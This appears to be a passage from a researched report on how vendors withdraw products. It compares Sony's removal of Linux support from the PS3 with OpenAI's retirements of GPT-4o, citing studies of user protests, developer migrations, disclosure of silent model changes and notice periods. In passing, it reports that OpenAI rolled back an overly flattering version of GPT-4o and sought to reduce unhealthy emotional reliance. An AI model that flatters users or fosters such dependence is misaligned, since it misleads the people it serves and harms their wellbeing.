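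Among consumers, monthly subscribers gain the least from these rules, because they can already leave within weeks. A vendor can also avoid a dispute over its change clause by properly ending the contract and offering a new one, as the Berlin court suggested to Sony. Businesses that build software on a model gain nothing, because the directive protects only consumers.

In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on another law, the Digital Fairness Act, which deals with subjects including subscriptions and other digital contracts. AI vendors with European consumers can already find the requirements for a change clause in Article 19, which applies to them now.

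## What restriction costs a vendor in trust

Sony's settlement with OtherOS owners came to 37.5 cents for each console it covered. A company can pay that little in damages, or nothing, and still lose customers who stop believing its promises. In 2011, Judge Seeborg found no legal wrong in the removal but doubted that it was good for customer loyalty. Lost loyalty could easily cost a company more than a settlement, but the loss is much harder to measure.

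### Sony's sales after the update

Sony released Update 3.21 on 1 April 2010, the first day of its financial year, so its annual figures separate results before the update from those after it. It had sold 35.7 million PS3s by the previous day, according to GameSpot's *Sony game division loses $890 million, PS3 sales hit 35.7 million*. Over the next twelve months it sold another 14.3 million, up from 13 million the year before, Game Developer reported. Sales of PS3 games rose from 115.6 million to 147.9 million copies, and the division that included PlayStation returned to profit.

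The results were mixed. Sony missed its forecast of 15 million console sales by 700,000, and in the last quarter it sold slightly fewer than a year earlier, according to VideoGamer's *PS3 console sales up year-on-year*. Game Developer reported that sales fell to 13.9 million the following year, despite a price cut. By then Sony had also been hit by the PSN intrusion, the earthquake in Japan and floods in Thailand.

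None of these figures isolates the effect of removing OtherOS. The year after the update was also the first full year of the cheaper Slim, and Sony launched a motion controller, PlayStation Move. Sony Computer Entertainment's *PlayStation®3 Sales Reach 50 Million Units Worldwide* (2011) reports that Move had sold 8 million units by early April 2011. Both products probably raised PS3 sales. Most people who bought a new PS3 that year presumably bought a Slim, which had never run Linux, so they lost nothing in the update.

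A modest loss of trust would not show up in the sales totals. Suppose the update drove away 1% of the people who would otherwise have bought a PS3 that year. Sony would have sold about 144,000 fewer consoles, which is small compared with that year's sales increase of 1.3 million. At $299 each, those consoles would have brought in about $43 million at retail, more than eleven times the settlement. The lost profit would have been smaller and mostly from games.

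The rest of the evidence on Sony's reputation is testimony. One commenter on Techdirt's *Judge Says OtherOS Removal Was A Bad Business Decision But Not Illegal* asked why anyone would want to go near a Sony product after the company had sued Hotz. Another pointed out that some universities had used OtherOS to teach console programming, so Sony had annoyed students who might later make games for it. Others did not see why people were upset.

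The comment about students suggests that a small group of unhappy customers may matter a great deal if they have unusual skills, an effect that sales figures would not show. The fail0verflow hackers, for example, said they broke the PS3's security because Sony had removed OtherOS. There is no comparable evidence that any game developer refused to work with Sony.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

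Researchers have studied customers' reactions much more closely in the case of GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed it for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count. OpenAI asked the old model to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5.

Paying customers objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman assured users they would get ample notice of any future retirement.

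The argument continued after users got the model back. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, regardless of which model the user had picked. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon, then deleted the post. According to Wu, remarks like this helped make the dispute worse.

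On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave subscribers 15 days' notice, about the minimum it suggests for experimental preview models in its API. OpenAI (2026) said that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now had better personalities, more help with creative work and controls for tone, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

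By OpenAI's account, retiring GPT-4o was an ordinary product decision. The company did not cite safety, although it had rolled back an overly flattering version of the model in April 2025 and had presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance.

The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say whether it had counted everyone on ChatGPT or only the subscribers who could still select the model. If it counted everyone, and one user in twenty paid, then 2% of the people who could select the model used it. Sony made a similar argument when it estimated that fewer than 2,000 owners had ever used OtherOS. Low usage is a fair reason to stop spending money on a feature, but it does not show how much the remaining users lose.

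Businesses and universities could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, longer than other customers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use dated versions through the API, but not the latest one. Wu found that OpenAI had offered an API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, then removed it on 17 February without ever publishing a dated copy. A user willing to pay for API access therefore could not get back quite the same model.

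OpenAI faced similar complaints in November 2026, when it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some users thought the replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse.

### What the protesters wrote

Users who wanted GPT-4o back gathered under the hashtag #keep4o. The first study of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them into ten categories, agreeing closely.

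Of these posts, 611 (41.2%) fitted at least one category. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Only 6.3% did both. The two groups had different complaints. One person who had lost a companion named Rui wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui", while another who used the model as a creative partner called its removal without notice a huge blow to business.

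Lai also argues that taking away users' choice turned private disappointment into a campaign about rights. To test this, Lai searched the posts for language about lost choice and about rights or consent. Of the posts that explicitly mentioned losing a choice, 30.6% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others.

That result depends on very few posts. Only 72 stated the loss of choice explicitly, and the 41 milder ones mentioned rights no more often than other posts did. The whole difference comes from the 31 that used words like "forced", 16 of which also mentioned rights. People who complain of being forced are likely to talk about rights anyway, so the two measures overlap. Lai calls the pattern suggestive and does not claim to have shown causation. It does fit the OtherOS dispute, in which owners were angriest about having to choose between Linux and PSN.

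Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts. Wu wrote the categories and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, apply them. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
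| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Most of what these users say they lost is hard to find on a feature list, which helps explain why OpenAI could point to real improvements and still not satisfy them.

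Users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46.3% of the posts that contained demands, slightly more than the 42.1% in which they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about a fifth, they objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available, including the switching between models that Turley had confirmed.

The exact percentages are tentative. Wu has so far compared the automatic coding of reasons with coding by four other AI models and one person on 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement. Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands in the same way.

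Neither study can show how ChatGPT users in general felt. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to post under #keep4o. Both studies also count posts rather than people, and the average account in Wu's sample wrote almost ten, so a few committed people could shift the percentages. People may also exaggerate when they post for an audience.

The samples also don't show whether OpenAI lost business. Lai found few people describing a move to another company's model, and only 2.3% of Wu's posts were mainly about alternatives. But someone who cancelled in August and was happy elsewhere would probably have stopped posting. To measure the loss, a researcher would need cancellation figures from before and after the change, preferably compared with those for customers who kept the old model.

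### Whether customers leave

Software offers some evidence of what customers do, rather than what they say. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved a project off a retired model. Kim matched 5,139 changes to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people checked a sample of 300 and found only 62% were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the main estimates to allow for false matches.

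Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different vendor. Another 16% added a second vendor and kept the first. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to leave their vendor than those that had migrated in time.

Low switching is a poor measure of trust, though it looks reassuring for vendors. Changing to the same vendor's next model often means editing one name in the code, while changing vendors can mean rewriting and retesting more of it. A programmer may stay with the old vendor for this project and choose another for the next, and Kim would not see that decision. The search also misses abandoned projects. Many of the projects were small, so large companies with contracts may behave differently.

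Customers who can easily switch often leave a model well before its vendor retires it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to most companies' models. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Vendors announced a model's retirement after a median of eleven months and stopped serving it after sixteen. At the time of the announcement, the model had about a fortieth of its peak share left.

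A leading model's share took about nine weeks to halve in programming and seven months in role-play. OpenRouter does not cover ChatGPT subscribers, so the comparison with GPT-4o is an inference, but it suggests that the last remaining customers include many for whom a more capable model is not a good substitute. A vendor that waits until usage is tiny will upset fewer people, but they may be the most attached.

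### Changes that vendors do not announce

Sony told owners what Update 3.21 would remove, but a company that hosts an AI model can change it without telling anyone, and its customers may only suspect that something is different. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much nine AI developers disclose about such changes. They asked up to 29 questions about each company's version names, change logs, retirement rules and safety reports, and checked the answers against public documents and the API.

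OpenAI scored highest in total points, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest with 8. The average was 16.4. One person did the scoring, and a second checked whether the evidence supported it. The detailed results are more useful than the ranking:

| What the company discloses | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned model names in its API | 9 of 9 |
| A public log of releases and changes | 8 of 9 |
| Which changes affect safety | 2 of 9 |
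| Which dated version its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it changed the model behind it through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers could follow those changes by reading the published notes. Only three or four of the nine companies documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions, the changes a customer would find hardest to detect alone.

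The study measures disclosure, not how often companies change models secretly. But poor disclosure can damage trust even when nothing has changed. If a model gives a bad answer, a customer who cannot check the version may reasonably wonder whether the vendor has made the model worse, and the vendor has no easy way to prove otherwise. Six of the nine companies also have terms that ban or could discourage independent testing.

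Better proof that a model is unchanged is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployed version with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer who saves the code can later check that the version is identical. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other fifteen companies they studied.

### Notice periods

Notice has the most evidence behind it of any practice meant to soften a retirement. By Kim's estimate, 82% of genuine migrations came after the model had shut down. Not all of those projects had been broken in the meantime. The checkers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to live software that had failed, and most of the others as planned changes or tidying up. The share of late migrations varied widely between retirements, as these unadjusted figures show:

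| Retired model or service | Vendor | Notice in days | Migrated after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |

Kim concludes that longer notice greatly reduces late migration. The case for a full year looks good, but it rests on one service, the Assistants API. Developers had to rewrite code to replace it, so they had more reason to plan ahead. The benefit of six months over two is less certain, because almost everyone using GPT-4 Vision still moved late after about six months' notice. Anthropic gave all the shorter notices and OpenAI all the longer ones, so differences between their customers may explain part of the difference in late migration.

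Kim argues that vendors would lose few customers by giving longer notice, since hardly any leave. But the same finding gives vendors little commercial reason to offer it. If 92% of customers stay after two months' notice, a company that wants its computing power back may see no need to wait a year.

Vendors' current promises about retiring models differ. OpenAI's API policy, as of November 2026, promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' for specialised ones, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and publishes dates before which it will not retire a current model, while Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date, according to Kim. Microsoft's *Model retirements* documentation, as of April 2026, promised at least 12 months' availability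 for standard models and six more for existing customers.

A published promise can help customers plan, but it also gives them grounds to complain if the vendor seems to break it. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI told developers that it would shut down its remaining standard GPT-4o versions, along with GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. The models appear to qualify for six months' notice but got three, and OpenAI's retirement page gives no reason. One developer complained in the title of a thread on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

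The exception for safety makes an unexplained short notice worse, because customers cannot tell whether OpenAI found a danger, made a mistake or simply wanted the models gone. If a company often shortens its notice without saying why, customers may be less likely to believe it in a real emergency. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares models retired for safety with models retired for cost.

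### Other ways to soften a retirement

Running the old model beside the new one lets customers compare them and move when they are ready. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o for six months, though only after users pressured it. It now offers some older models to large organisations and universities for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

The evidence for this practice is mixed. By OpenAI's figures, nearly everyone had moved to newer models by January 2026. But Wu found that daily posting under #keep4o peaked higher around the final retirement than during the first removal. The extra months made the transition easy for most users, but they also gave committed users time to organise. The anger may also have been partly about the notice period, since OpenAI gave 15 days after Altman had promised ample warning. Sony had a similar problem when it removed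 OtherOS after assuring owners in 2009 that it would stay.

Dated versions have a clearer purpose, which is to keep a business's tests valid until the version is retired. No study here measures whether they improve trust, and they can leave a developer unprepared if he or she forgets the shutdown date. Kim found this to be the cause in only 6 of 118 migrations. OpenAI now includes shutdown dates in the model data that software can request, so a program could warn its owner automatically.

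There is almost no evidence on refunds. In Wu's sample, only 311 posts, or 1.1% of those making a demand, asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Refunds probably would not have satisfied most protesters. But many ChatGPT subscribers pay monthly and had little money to recover, so the result should not be applied to someone who paid for a year or bought a device.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires, as Kim notes. It could therefore bring a model back later or let researchers study it. Customers get no access in the meantime, and nobody has measured whether the commitment makes them trust the company more.

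Some GPT-4o users want OpenAI to release the model's weights. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, described a proposal that a campaigner called BlueBeba posted on 7 October. OpenAI would publish the finished model's weights under a suitable licence but keep its training data and methods private, and it would not have to keep running the model. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too valuable to release even though it also considered the model too outdated to offer.

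The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because an old model may still contain methods a rival could learn from, and OpenAI could not recall the model once it was published. Only 3.5% of the posts in which Wu found a demand included one for long-term preservation or independent use, but Wu's data end in March 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.
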